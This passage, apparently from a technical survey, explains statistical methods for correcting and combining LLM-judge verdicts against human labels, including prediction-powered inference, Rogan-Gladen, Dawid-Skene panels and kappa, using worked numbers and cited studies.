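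The judge in the example agrees with the readers on 80% of the answers, but its 100,000 verdicts are worth only about 300 extra readings. Without a judge, people would need to read about 800 answers to reach the same margin of 3.5 points.

The saving depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. When the judge grades far more outputs than people read, PPI++ cuts the variance by the fraction ρ², and it cuts the readings needed for a given margin by the same fraction. For yes-or-no verdicts,

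ρ² = J² × T(1 − T) / (P(1 − P))

In the example this is 0.36 × 0.25 / 0.24 = 0.375. Squaring J is costly, because a J of 0.6 sounds respectable and 0.36 does not. The rest of the formula brings in the true rate, and it makes matters worse when bad outputs are rare:

| Share of readings saved | 50% good | 95% good | 99% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | 38% | 15% | 4% |
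| Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.95 | 81% | 45% | 14% |

The second judge is right 95% of the time in every column. But when only one answer in 100 is bad, only about 16% of the answers it rejects are bad, so a rejection is weak evidence. This is a problem for safety claims, which usually concern rare failures, because they require people to read the most answers, and an imperfect judge reduces that reading the least.

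Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least about 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. Even at 0.4, with 30 labels and 300 judge scores per condition, the judge adds only about as much as 17 more labels would.

Earlier automatic metrics gave similar results. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty et al., 2018) used the same idea under the name of control variates, which are quantities that vary with the one being estimated and whose averages are easy to find. For news summaries, the metric VecSim had a data efficiency of 1.06, roughly the benefit of 6% more human ratings. In another comparison, replacing VecSim with the word-overlap metric ROUGE-1 raised the data efficiency from 1.03 to 1.16.

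Language models are better judges than those metrics, and the gains have grown. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) measured how many of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50 and cost $946. Human labels alone would need about 48 queries to reach that precision, so the judge saved labelling about 18, at more than $50 each. Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries, a hundred for each labelled one, gave nearly the same precision as 60,000, so most of that spending was unnecessary.

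The same article reports a test in a live search system at Amazon. Experts spent two hours labelling 100 examples, and the corrected estimates ranked three versions of the system. A trial with real customers produced the same order, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. The raw judge's scores were too high for all three versions by similar amounts and did not distinguish them. This is encouraging, but it is a single ranking of three versions, and a random guess would get that right one time in six.

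### Comparing systems when the judge has a taste

If a judge's average error differs between two systems, comparing their raw pass rates or scores can rank them in the wrong order. Arawjo illustrates this with a student building an interview coach. The student adds two dozen rules for plain writing to the coach's instructions, and a judge then scores 60 pieces of feedback from each version, each out of 25. The plain version scores 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, which looks like a tie.

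But the judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and the new rules make the feedback shorter. The student labels 15 randomly chosen items from each version without knowing which version produced them. Correcting each version's score with its own labels puts the plain version ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The labels also agree closely with the judge, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so someone who checked only agreement would trust the tie.

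The correction removes the judge's average error whatever its cause, so the student never needs to suspect a bias toward length. But Arawjo invented the data for this example and set the bias to almost exactly cancel a true gain of 1.5 points. Over 60 simulated draws, the correction recovered 1.46 points on average but reversed the verdict in only about 63% of the draws.

A second demonstration uses real student essays on four topics, which trained raters had scored almost identically. Statistical tests on the average score of six AI judges found significant differences between topics, even though the judges' agreement with the raters was "substantial" by the usual standard. The differences were no longer significant after a correction with 30 labels per topic. Arawjo repeated the labelling 300 times with different random essays, and the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of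 the time. The labels alone gave the same rate, so the judges added precision, equivalent to about 17 more labels per topic.

### What the labels have to be like

Prediction-powered inference requires no assumption about the judge, but several about the labels. The labeled answers must be a random sample, as they must be for estimating any rate. Suppose an evaluator instead labels the 2,500 user-flagged answers from the previous section, of which 2,000 were bad. With the usual error rates, the judge accepts 600 of the bad answers and rejects 50 of the 500 good ones, so it overstates the share of good answers in this sample by 22 points. Subtracting 22 points from the judge's overall acceptance rate of 60% gives 38%, when the true rate is 50%.

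The judge must also be independent of the labelled sample. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the 500 labels, it will make fewer errors on those 500 outputs than on the other 99,500. The correction will then be too small, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the interval will be too narrow. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as tuning, such as looking over the disagreements and changing a sentence of the instructions. The evaluator can avoid the problem by tuning the judge on some of the labels and using only the rest for the correction.

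Perfect agreement in a small sample causes a related problem. If the judge and the readers agree on all 30 labels, every error is zero and the correction treats the judge as perfect. By the rule of three, the judge's error rate could still be nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labels, one for a mistake in each direction.

Finally, the readers have to be competent, because every method here estimates what they would say if they read everything. If they pass one bad answer in ten, their labels will put the true rate at 55%, and all four methods will converge on 55% with a margin of error that doesn't account for their mistakes. Lee and colleagues assume that readers agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. When competent people can't agree, Arawjo advises against using a judge to extend their labels to outputs they haven't read.

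### Labels from a different population

Labels are expensive, so evaluators often collect them once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues argue that this favours Rogan-Gladen, despite its wider margins. Suppose the 500 labels come from an older system whose answers were 75% good, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. At a true rate of 75% this judge's two kinds of error cancel, so its average error on the old answers is zero. If an evaluator uses those labels to correct the new system's 60% pass rate, the readers' count gives 75%, PPI++ gives 66%, and ordinary prediction-powered inference leaves the rate at 60%. Only Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%, because it uses the old labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates. In a simulation where the old true rate ranged from 25% to 75%, Lee and colleagues found that every method except theirs was biased.

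Their result assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. A judge that favours length violates this assumption whenever the new system writes longer answers. Suppose the judge used to accept 30% of bad answers and now accepts 50%. The pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, and Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates gives 67%, although the true rate is still 50%. Dividing by J turns the ten-point rise in the pass rate into a 17-point error. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can influence a judge, and suggest modelling such factors explicitly. Experiments are needed to show how far a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another.

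Chen and colleagues recommend the opposite because they assume the labels are a random sample of the population being judged. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, so the choice depends on whether anybody can read a random sample of the new outputs. If so, PPI++ is more precise and needs no assumptions about the judge's errors. If not, Rogan-Gladen is better when only the share of good answers has changed, but nobody can verify that without new labels. Even 50 new labels, half of them for bad answers, would settle little, because the estimated specificity would have a margin of error of about 20 points, barely enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.7.

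Angelopoulos and colleagues extend prediction-powered inference to certain kinds of distribution shift, and Divekar names drift between labelled and unlabelled queries as a limitation of the Amazon method.

### Starting from the precision that is needed

The calculations so far began with 500 labels and asked what margin they give. Someone planning an evaluation usually wants the reverse. Kim calls this combination of judge and readers two-stage sampling and shows how many readings it needs. The planner first works out n*, the number of readings that would give the desired precision without a judge. As the judge rates more and more outputs, the number of readings still needed falls towards a floor:

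minimum readings = n* × (1 − ρ²)

In the worked example, n* is about 2,400 for a margin of two points. With a ρ² of 0.375, the floor is 1,500, so the judge can cut the reading time from 120 hours to 75 but no lower, however many verdicts it gives.

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, which makes the floor 60. If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, 65 expert readings are enough, and a team willing to read 100 outputs needs only 400 judge ratings. Collecting more ratings from a weak judge barely reduces the expert reading needed. With n* at 100 and ρ² at 0.1, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the expert readings from 95 to 92, whereas at a ρ² of 0.8 it reduces them from 33 to 25.

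The planner has to get ρ² from a pilot study or from earlier work with a similar judge, and overestimating it makes the result less precise than planned. Suppose someone wants the precision of 500 readings, expects a ρ² of 0.7 and therefore reads only 150 answers. If ρ² turns out to be 0.375, the margin of error will be 6.3 points instead of the planned 4.4. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives similar formulas for studies that test a hypothesis. It also describes a cruder mistake, counting the machine's predictions as if they were human labels, which leads to too small a planned sample.

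### Certifying that failures are below a limit

A regulator or a safety team may not need an estimate, only to know whether fewer than, say, 10% of the outputs are bad, with at most a 5% chance of approving a system that doesn't meet that limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a threshold for the judge's rejection rate. The judge in the example rejects 10% of good answers and 70% of bad ones. If exactly 10% of the answers were bad, it would reject 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 16%, of all answers. A rejection rate clearly below 16% is therefore evidence that the system meets the limit.

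How far below depends on how well the evaluator knows the judge's error rates. Suppose the 500 labels contain 30 bad answers and 470 good ones. The method subtracts an allowance for the uncertainty in both error rates and in the rejection rate, which lowers the cutoff from 16% to about 13.5%. A system with 6% bad answers would have a rejection rate of about 13.6%, so it would narrowly miss certification. Counting the bad answers among the 500 labels would have been enough to approve it, because 30 is 6% of the sample, well under the 7.8% maximum for passing a one-sided test.

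Feng and colleagues prove that their test keeps the risk of approving an unsafe system at the chosen level, and they derive how good a judge must be for the test to beat counting. They concede that variants of prediction-powered inference detect safe systems more often. They prefer their own method because it reports the judge's two error rates, which help an evaluator choose a better judge or decide how many labels to buy.

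They also measured the effect of not knowing those rates. In comparisons with 100 labels and 10,000 judged outputs, every practical method did worse than a test that used the judge's exact error rates, a shortfall they call the "Oracle Gap". In the example above, knowing the rates exactly would put the cutoff at 15.8%, high enough to certify a system with up to 9.7% bad answers. More verdicts from the judge would not close the gap, since nearly all of the allowance comes from the 500 labels.

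## Theory: combining several judges and many scores into one number

Evaluators who distrust a single automated judge often run several and take the majority verdict. The argument for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet reasoned that if voters are right more often than not and vote independently, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right.

### Majority voting

Suppose each judge is right on 80% of outputs and the judges err independently. With three judges, the majority is right when all three are right (0.8³, or 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%), for a total of 89.6%. The majority is right 94.2% of the time with five judges and more than 99% with thirteen.

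Now suppose that 10% of the outputs mislead every judge at once. To be right 80% of the time overall, each judge must be right on 8/9 of the remaining outputs. Five judges then reach a correct majority on 98.8% of the remaining outputs, or 89.0% of the total, and adding more judges cannot raise the total above 90%. Unanimous verdicts are also much less reliable. The five judges agree unanimously on about 60% of outputs, and one in six of those verdicts is wrong, compared with one in a thousand if the judges erred independently.

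More accurate verdicts don't guarantee an accurate rate, either. The judge in the worked example accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. When half the answers are good, the majority verdict of five independent copies is right 91% of the time, compared with 80% for one copy, but it still accepts 57.7% of the answers. Like a single judge, a panel has its own error rates, and evaluators can correct for them with a labelled sample.

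### How often judges fail together

The usual measure of shared error is the correlation between judges' errors, averaged over all pairs. The design effect for grouped answers also applies here, with the votes on one output as the group, so n judges with an average correlation of ρ count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In the example where 10% of outputs mislead everyone, ρ is 0.44 and the five judges count as 1.8.

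Real panels give similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which lowers all these accuracy figures. But on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7.

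Using judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Individually, the three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five much weaker open models. A higher effective number of judges does not always mean higher accuracy. A panel of eleven strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of the three strong models had an effective number of 1.4 and was right 93.3% of the time.

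Shared errors also distort significance tests when analysts count votes instead of outputs. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one test set, with each pair judged by ten models. They found a significant difference in 79% of draws when they treated every vote as a separate observation, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

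A majority vote gives the worst judge as much influence as the best. Weighting the judges by accuracy would help, but measuring accuracy normally requires reference labels. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone.

The information comes from how often the judges agree. Suppose half the outputs are good and each judge errs equally often on good and bad ones. Judge A agrees with B on 66% of outputs and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they err independently and their accuracies are a and b,

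2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The left side is 0.32 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.16 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for both B and C.

The full model gives each judge a separate sensitivity and specificity, and finds them by repetition:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a provisional label.
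2. Compute the share of good outputs and every judge's error rates as if the provisional labels were true.
3. Use those rates to compute the probability that each output is good, given its votes.
4. Replace the provisional labels with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose A rejects an output that B and C accept. A good output gets those votes with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%, and a bad one with probability 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 8.1%. The output is therefore good with probability 4.9/13.0, or 38%, so the model classifies it as bad, as A did, even though the majority accepted it.

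The agreement rates would be the same if A were right 10% of the time, B and C were each right 30% of the time, and every verdict were reversed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses whichever of the two versions agrees better with the majority votes, which is reasonable as long as the majority is usually right.

### What a shared taste does to the estimates

Suppose B and C both favour long answers. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they now make many of the same mistakes, so they agree on 80% of outputs instead of 58%. The calculation for A becomes 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.6 = 0.17, which puts A's accuracy at 71%. The estimate for B and C rises to 89%. The best judge therefore gets the lowest estimate, because the other two agree so often.

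When A rejects an output that B and C accept, the model now gives a 96% probability that the output is good. The correct figure is 25%, because B and C both accept 60% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. The votes can't reveal the error, because with three judges the model's wrong accuracies reproduce the frequency of every voting pattern exactly. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption, arguing that LLMs share training data and much else. Without that assumption, the votes only narrow the judges' error rates to a range.

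In practice the model is sometimes more accurate than majority voting and sometimes much less accurate. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a set of human preferences between answers, where the model was right 55.1% of the time and the majority 70.1%. On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the model was right 73.5% of the time and the majority 69.1%. An evaluator without reference labels would not know which method was more accurate.

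### Models that allow for shared errors

CARE tries to separate quality from the tastes that judges share. It looks for a few hidden factors that explain why the judges' scores rise and fall together, and treats the strongest as quality and the others as tastes. In scores for scientific peer reviews, one of the other factors had a 0.49 correlation with review length. On six benchmarks where judges gave ratings, CARE's average error was about 17% lower than the error from simply averaging the judges. On six with two possible verdicts, the better of its two versions beat every rival on five. But on one of those five, the two versions scored 69.5% and 54.3% while majority voting scored 62.6%, so picking the wrong version would have been worse than majority voting. The method also depends on judges responding to quality more strongly than to anything else. If they respond most strongly to length,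 CARE will report length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking for this with a small set of human ratings.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly they tend to vote together. This tendency can differ between good and bad outputs, so it is itself evidence about quality. For example, the judges might vote as a block on good outputs, usually accepting but sometimes rejecting, while their votes on bad outputs are scattered, with rejections somewhat more common. A method that assumes the judges vote independently would treat a block of rejections as overwhelming evidence of a bad output. They prove that in such cases this method's error rate does not fall to zero however many judges vote, even though each judge is better than chance,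 while the best rule's error rate does.

With six judges, the fullest model was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answered a question, compared with 80% for majority voting. For toxic comments the figures were 79% and 69%, and for summaries 68% and 60%. For most of these results, the model learned from thousands of unlabelled outputs, and each added judge gives it more quantities to estimate.

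### Bounded error rates and reliability weights

Two other recent methods deal with scarce data, but neither removes the problem of shared errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses one judge and a small labelled sample. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates by finding the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, while keeping the error rates within bounds computed from the labelled sample. For example, if the judge rejected 18 of 25 bad answers, its rejection rate for bad answers must lie between about 60% and 80%.

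On toxic comments and on answers from the small model Alpaca-7B, this method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more labels would do. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's stated confidence and estimates each group separately. It cut the error by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest when labels were scarcest. The tradeoff is some bias. If the bounds exclude the judge's real error rates, collecting more verdicts does not remove the resulting error. When failures are rare, a wrong bound on how often the judge rejects good outputs matters most.

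*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) weights the judges on a panel by reliability without any labels. Its model comes from educational testing, where it relates students' ability to their answers. Here, each output has a hidden quality, and each judge has one number for how sharply its ratings rise with quality, plus thresholds for how strictly it uses the scale. On a five-point scale, each judge has 5 parameters, compared with 25 in a Dawid-Skene error table, so the estimates are more reliable on small sets.

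Ahn tested five judges on news summaries, dialogue replies and translations, and measured how closely the ranking from their combined scores matched the ranking from human ratings (1 is a perfect match). On all 1,600 summaries, AGORA scored 0.556, Dawid-Skene 0.555 and a plain average 0.521. With 50 summaries, the scores were 0.550, 0.529 and 0.526. At that size, AGORA beat Dawid-Skene in 98% of 60 random panels on summaries and in all 60 on dialogue. Adding as many as eight judges that rated at random barely changed AGORA's score on summaries but lowered the plain average's score from 0.536 to 0.436.

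Random judges are easy to handle because they agree with nobody. AGORA still assumes that judges err independently given an output's quality, and Ahn leaves dependence to future work. Judges with a common taste would look reliable under AGORA for the same reason B and C did above. A good ranking also doesn't show what share of the outputs is acceptable.

### From single outputs to a headline figure

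Even if every verdict is correct, averaging them can hide what changed. The headline rate is a weighted sum, the rate in each group of outputs multiplied by that group's share of the total. In this example, a company replaces a system that writes 100,000 answers:

| | Share of answers | Good answers, old system | Good answers, new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 80% | 85% |
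| Medical questions | 10% | 80% | 65% |
| All questions | 100% | 80% | 83% |

The average rises by three points while the number of bad medical answers rises from 2,000 to 3,500. A random sample of 500 answers from each system would probably include only about 50 medical ones. With groups that small, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 points, so a reader could easily miss the 15-point drop. Reading 250 medical answers from each system would reduce the margin to about 8 points.

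The average can also change when the system hasn't. Suppose a system gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. If 80% of this month's questions are easy, it scores 82%. If people learn to bring it harder problems and only 60% of next month's questions are easy, it scores 74%. An improved system that got 92% and 54% right would score 76.8% next month, about five points lower than the old one scored this month, despite being better at both kinds of question. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A fair comparison uses the same mix of questions for both systems. With this month's 80/20 mix, the old system scores 82% and the improved one 84.4%.

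A change of topic can also change the judge's error rates, as longer answers did in the earlier example. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), evaluators can't in general assume that error rates measured on one AI agent apply to another.

### What to report beside the mean

An evaluator should publish the rate for each group that matters, along with its margin of error, the number of outputs people read in the group, and the group's share of the total, so that others can recompute the average for a different mix. It is best to name the groups before reading any outputs. If an evaluator reads 25 answers in each of 20 groups and the true rate is 80% in all of them, the worst group will typically score about 65% by chance. For comparisons over time, the evaluator should report the average for a fixed mix as well as for the current one.

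When outputs have scores instead of verdicts, a report should give the share of outputs below a minimum standard along with the average. A system that always scores 4 out of 5 has the same mean as one that scores 5 on 80% of outputs and 0 on the rest.

To judge a panel's reliability, readers need each judge's error rates and the correlation between the judges' errors, both measured on a labelled sample. A low correlation does not by itself show that the panel is reliable. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which a group of judges failed together on more and more of the pairs, and the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority verdicts became less reliable. When the evidence does not separate the systems being compared, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends reporting the set of ranks each could hold instead of a single order.

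## Experiments: automated judges compared with human readers

Researchers often test an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with readers' labels on the same outputs. Many published comparisons report only a single agreement figure, which can be very high even for a judge that misses every failure.

### Agreement beyond chance

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 language models from nine providers make about 541,000 judgements on three existing benchmarks. For each item, the judge chose the better of two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs with experts' verdicts, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower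 than its agreement rate.

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the reference labels would agree if the verdicts of each were assigned at random in their usual proportions. In the worked example, 50% of the reference labels are accepts, and the judge accepts 60% of answers. Both would accept an answer by chance 30% of the time and both would reject it 20% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. The observed agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

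Chance agreement rises as failures get rarer, as the same judge shows on better systems. Its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7 in every row:

| Share of good answers | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 89% | 83% | 0.34 |
| 99% | 90% | 89% | 0.10 |

In the last row, a judge that accepted everything would have a kappa of 0 but would agree with the readers 99% of the time. Ranking judges by raw agreement would therefore put it above a judge that catches 70% of the failures.

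Kappa has the opposite weakness. It fell from 0.60 to 0.10 although the judge had not changed, while Youden's J is 0.6 in all three rows. A kappa measured on one population therefore does not apply to another with a different failure rate. An evaluator also cannot recover the judge's sensitivity and specificity from kappa alone.

Chance also explains less of the MT-Bench gap between raw agreement and kappa than Norman and colleagues suggest. MT-Bench allows ties, and their raw agreement excludes the pairs that the experts called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, agreed with the experts on 84.9% of pairs. With chance agreement at one third, the figure they use for MT-Bench, its kappa would be 0.77. They report 0.51, which would require chance agreement of 69%. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from comparing two different sets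 of pairs. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the same judge has 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to what the formula predicts, and the average gap across judges is 10 points.

### A judge that called every response faithful

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risks in child welfare, health care and employment. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the 9,240 responses on five questions, including whether the code estimated the right quantity and whether the explanation described the code accurately. One of the researchers graded a sample by hand with the same rubric.

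The main validation sample for the five newest models had 105 responses. The judge and the researcher agreed on whether the explanation was accurate for 102 of them (97%), but kappa was 0 because the judge rated every explanation accurate, including three that the researcher found inaccurate. They agreed on whether the code estimated the right quantity for 104 responses, and kappa was 0.95. Failures were more common on that question (the kappa implies roughly one response in ten), and the judge found nearly all of them.

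Three missed inaccurate explanations are too few to show that the judge cannot detect them. A judge that catches 63% of inaccurate explanations would miss three in a row about 5% of the time. In a separate sample of 45 responses chosen because they were hard to grade, the judge agreed with the researcher on 43 (kappa = 0.65), so it had recognised some inaccurate explanations.

The judge's misses still affect one of the study's results. A response counted as misleading if it claimed to estimate the right quantity but the code failed to do so or the explanation misdescribed the code. When the prompts described the practical setting, the judge found 2 misleading responses among 1,350 from the newest models (0.15%). In the validation sample, it overlooked inaccurate explanations in about 3% of responses. Not all of those would have claimed to estimate the right quantity, but the true rate of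 misleading responses could be several times 0.15%.

Two raters who agree perfectly can also get a kappa of 0. If both accept every output, observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0, which the software behind *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records as 0. Low values above 0 can also mislead. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated machine-written legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14 because nearly every rating was at the top of the scale, yet all three ranked the study's three settings in the same order. Only the underlying counts distinguish these situations, so a report should give the number of good and bad outputs the readers found and how many of each the judge accepted.

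### Error rates borrowed from another model

A judge's quality depends on what it judges. Among Norman's 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Some of this movement is noise in the MT-Bench ranking, because the 21 kappas there lie within 0.14 of one another, while on JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88.

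*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler of the job-search company Indeed, examines what happens when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and reuses them for another's. Suppose the evaluator corrects the pass rates of models A and B with the Rogan-Gladen formula and the same error rates. The specificity terms cancel in the subtraction, leaving

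estimated difference = (pass rate of B − pass rate of A) / J

J is positive for any judge better than chance, so this correction never changes which model is ahead. It only enlarges the raw difference, including any part caused by the judge treating the two models differently.

Fiedler also derives the bias for a single model. If T is the model's true rate, and the judge's error rates on this model differ from the borrowed ones,

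bias = (T × change in sensitivity − (1 − T) × change in specificity) / J

Suppose 75% of a model's answers are good, and the judge's acceptance rate for good answers is five points lower than it was for the model that supplied the labels. The estimated share of good answers is then about 6 points too low if J is 0.6, and about 19 if J is 0.2.

Switching to PPI++ does not help if the labels still come from another model. The weight λ then has to be 1/J for the estimate to be right on average, which makes PPI++ identical to Rogan-Gladen. In the worked example, that weight would be 1.67, compared with 0.625 for the model's own labels. The difference matters most for bad judges, because as J approaches zero, the best weight with the model's own labels also approaches zero, while the weight required with another model's labels grows without limit.

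Fiedler's simulations compared two models whose true rates were five points apart. In one series, the judge's J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.6 for the second. At the largest mismatch, the shared correction estimated the difference between the models less accurately than the raw pass rates did, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. In another series, J differed by only 0.05 between the models, but the shared correction's intervals still missed the true difference too often, even when the judge was moderately good. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept coverage close to 95% in both series.

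The real-data test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects, answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the benchmark's answer key, not from human readers. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions to measure error rates. For the shared correction, he used only the labels for Qwen's answers, as a company might when it already has labels for its current model and wants to test a challenger.

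These are the results with Mistral Large as judge, in percentage points, with a positive number meaning that Gemma 3 is better:

| Subject | True difference | Raw pass rates | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | PPI++, each model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

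In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw comparison favoured the wrong model. The correction divided the raw difference of −12.7 by Mistral's J for Qwen, 0.38, and got −33.0, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4 that excludes the true difference. With the second judge, the correction similarly moved the difference from −11.5 to −21.8. Correcting each model separately with Rogan-Gladen avoided this confident error, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 because Mistral's J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the difference threefold. With a judge this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3 may have done relatively better on those than on the rest.

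The design probably made the judges look worse than they are. When a model picks the right letter after bad reasoning, the answer key counts the answer as correct, but a judge following its instructions should reject it. The judges may therefore seem harsh towards Gemma 3 partly because their criterion differs from the answer key's.

The warning signs were weaker in the other subjects. In maths, the interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero, so a check would not have flagged the reuse, yet the correction turned a tie into a significant loss for Gemma 3. In law, the raw comparison was almost exactly right only because Mistral Large greatly overestimated both models' pass rates by about the same amount. It passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true rates were 33% and 31%.

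Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate J separately for each model before sharing labels across models, and report the difference in J with its interval. This again requires labels for the new model.

### When readers disagree

The comparisons so far treat the reference labels as settled, but experts can disagree. In 13 studies reviewed by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one of the reviewed studies, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of outputs but matched the majority on only 51%. When experts split two to one on a yes-or-no question, any verdict matches at least one of them, so matching at least one expert is easy on the outputs that are hardest to judge.

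Readers may also think more than one verdict is reasonable, but the usual procedure makes them choose one per output. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue for letting readers mark every verdict they consider reasonable and then measuring how well the judge's verdicts match those sets. The study tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factuality.

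Allowing readers to give several verdicts changed the ranking of the automated judges. On a set of online comments rated for toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first of eight and Mistral Small seventh when readers had to choose one verdict, as is usual. When readers could give several, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with the readers than Mistral Small.

When readers must choose between yes and no, their answers lose information that adding more readers cannot restore. An even split on whether a comment is toxic could mean that each reader is sure of their verdict, or that every reader finds both verdicts defensible and picks one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the sets of defensible verdicts from single choices unless the task gives readers an option for such cases, for example "maybe" when both yes and no are reasonable.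 They would let the person using the ratings decide how to treat these outputs. A content moderator might count a comment as toxic if it is toxic on any reasonable reading. In an aggregate claim, this decision can change the reported rate by as much as the share of ambiguous outputs, and the margin of error doesn't include that change.

Whole studies can also produce conflicting results. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, examined three published studies in which people rated machine-written text. Other teams had repeated each study twice under closely matched conditions. For each study, one repetition supported the original findings and the other contradicted them. Huidrom and Belz gave panels of three or four open language models the same rating instructions as the human raters.

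| Text that people rated | Repetition that contradicted the original | Judge panels |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of fact-checks, from three systems | Correlation of −0.54 with the original | Correlations of 0.84 to 0.99 with the original, −0.66 to 0.01 with the contradicting repetition |
| Summaries of ten meetings | Correlation near 0 | Nine panels, all agreeing with the original and the other repetition |
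| Summaries of basketball games | Ranked a template-based system best | Two panels, both ranking that system worst, as the original had |

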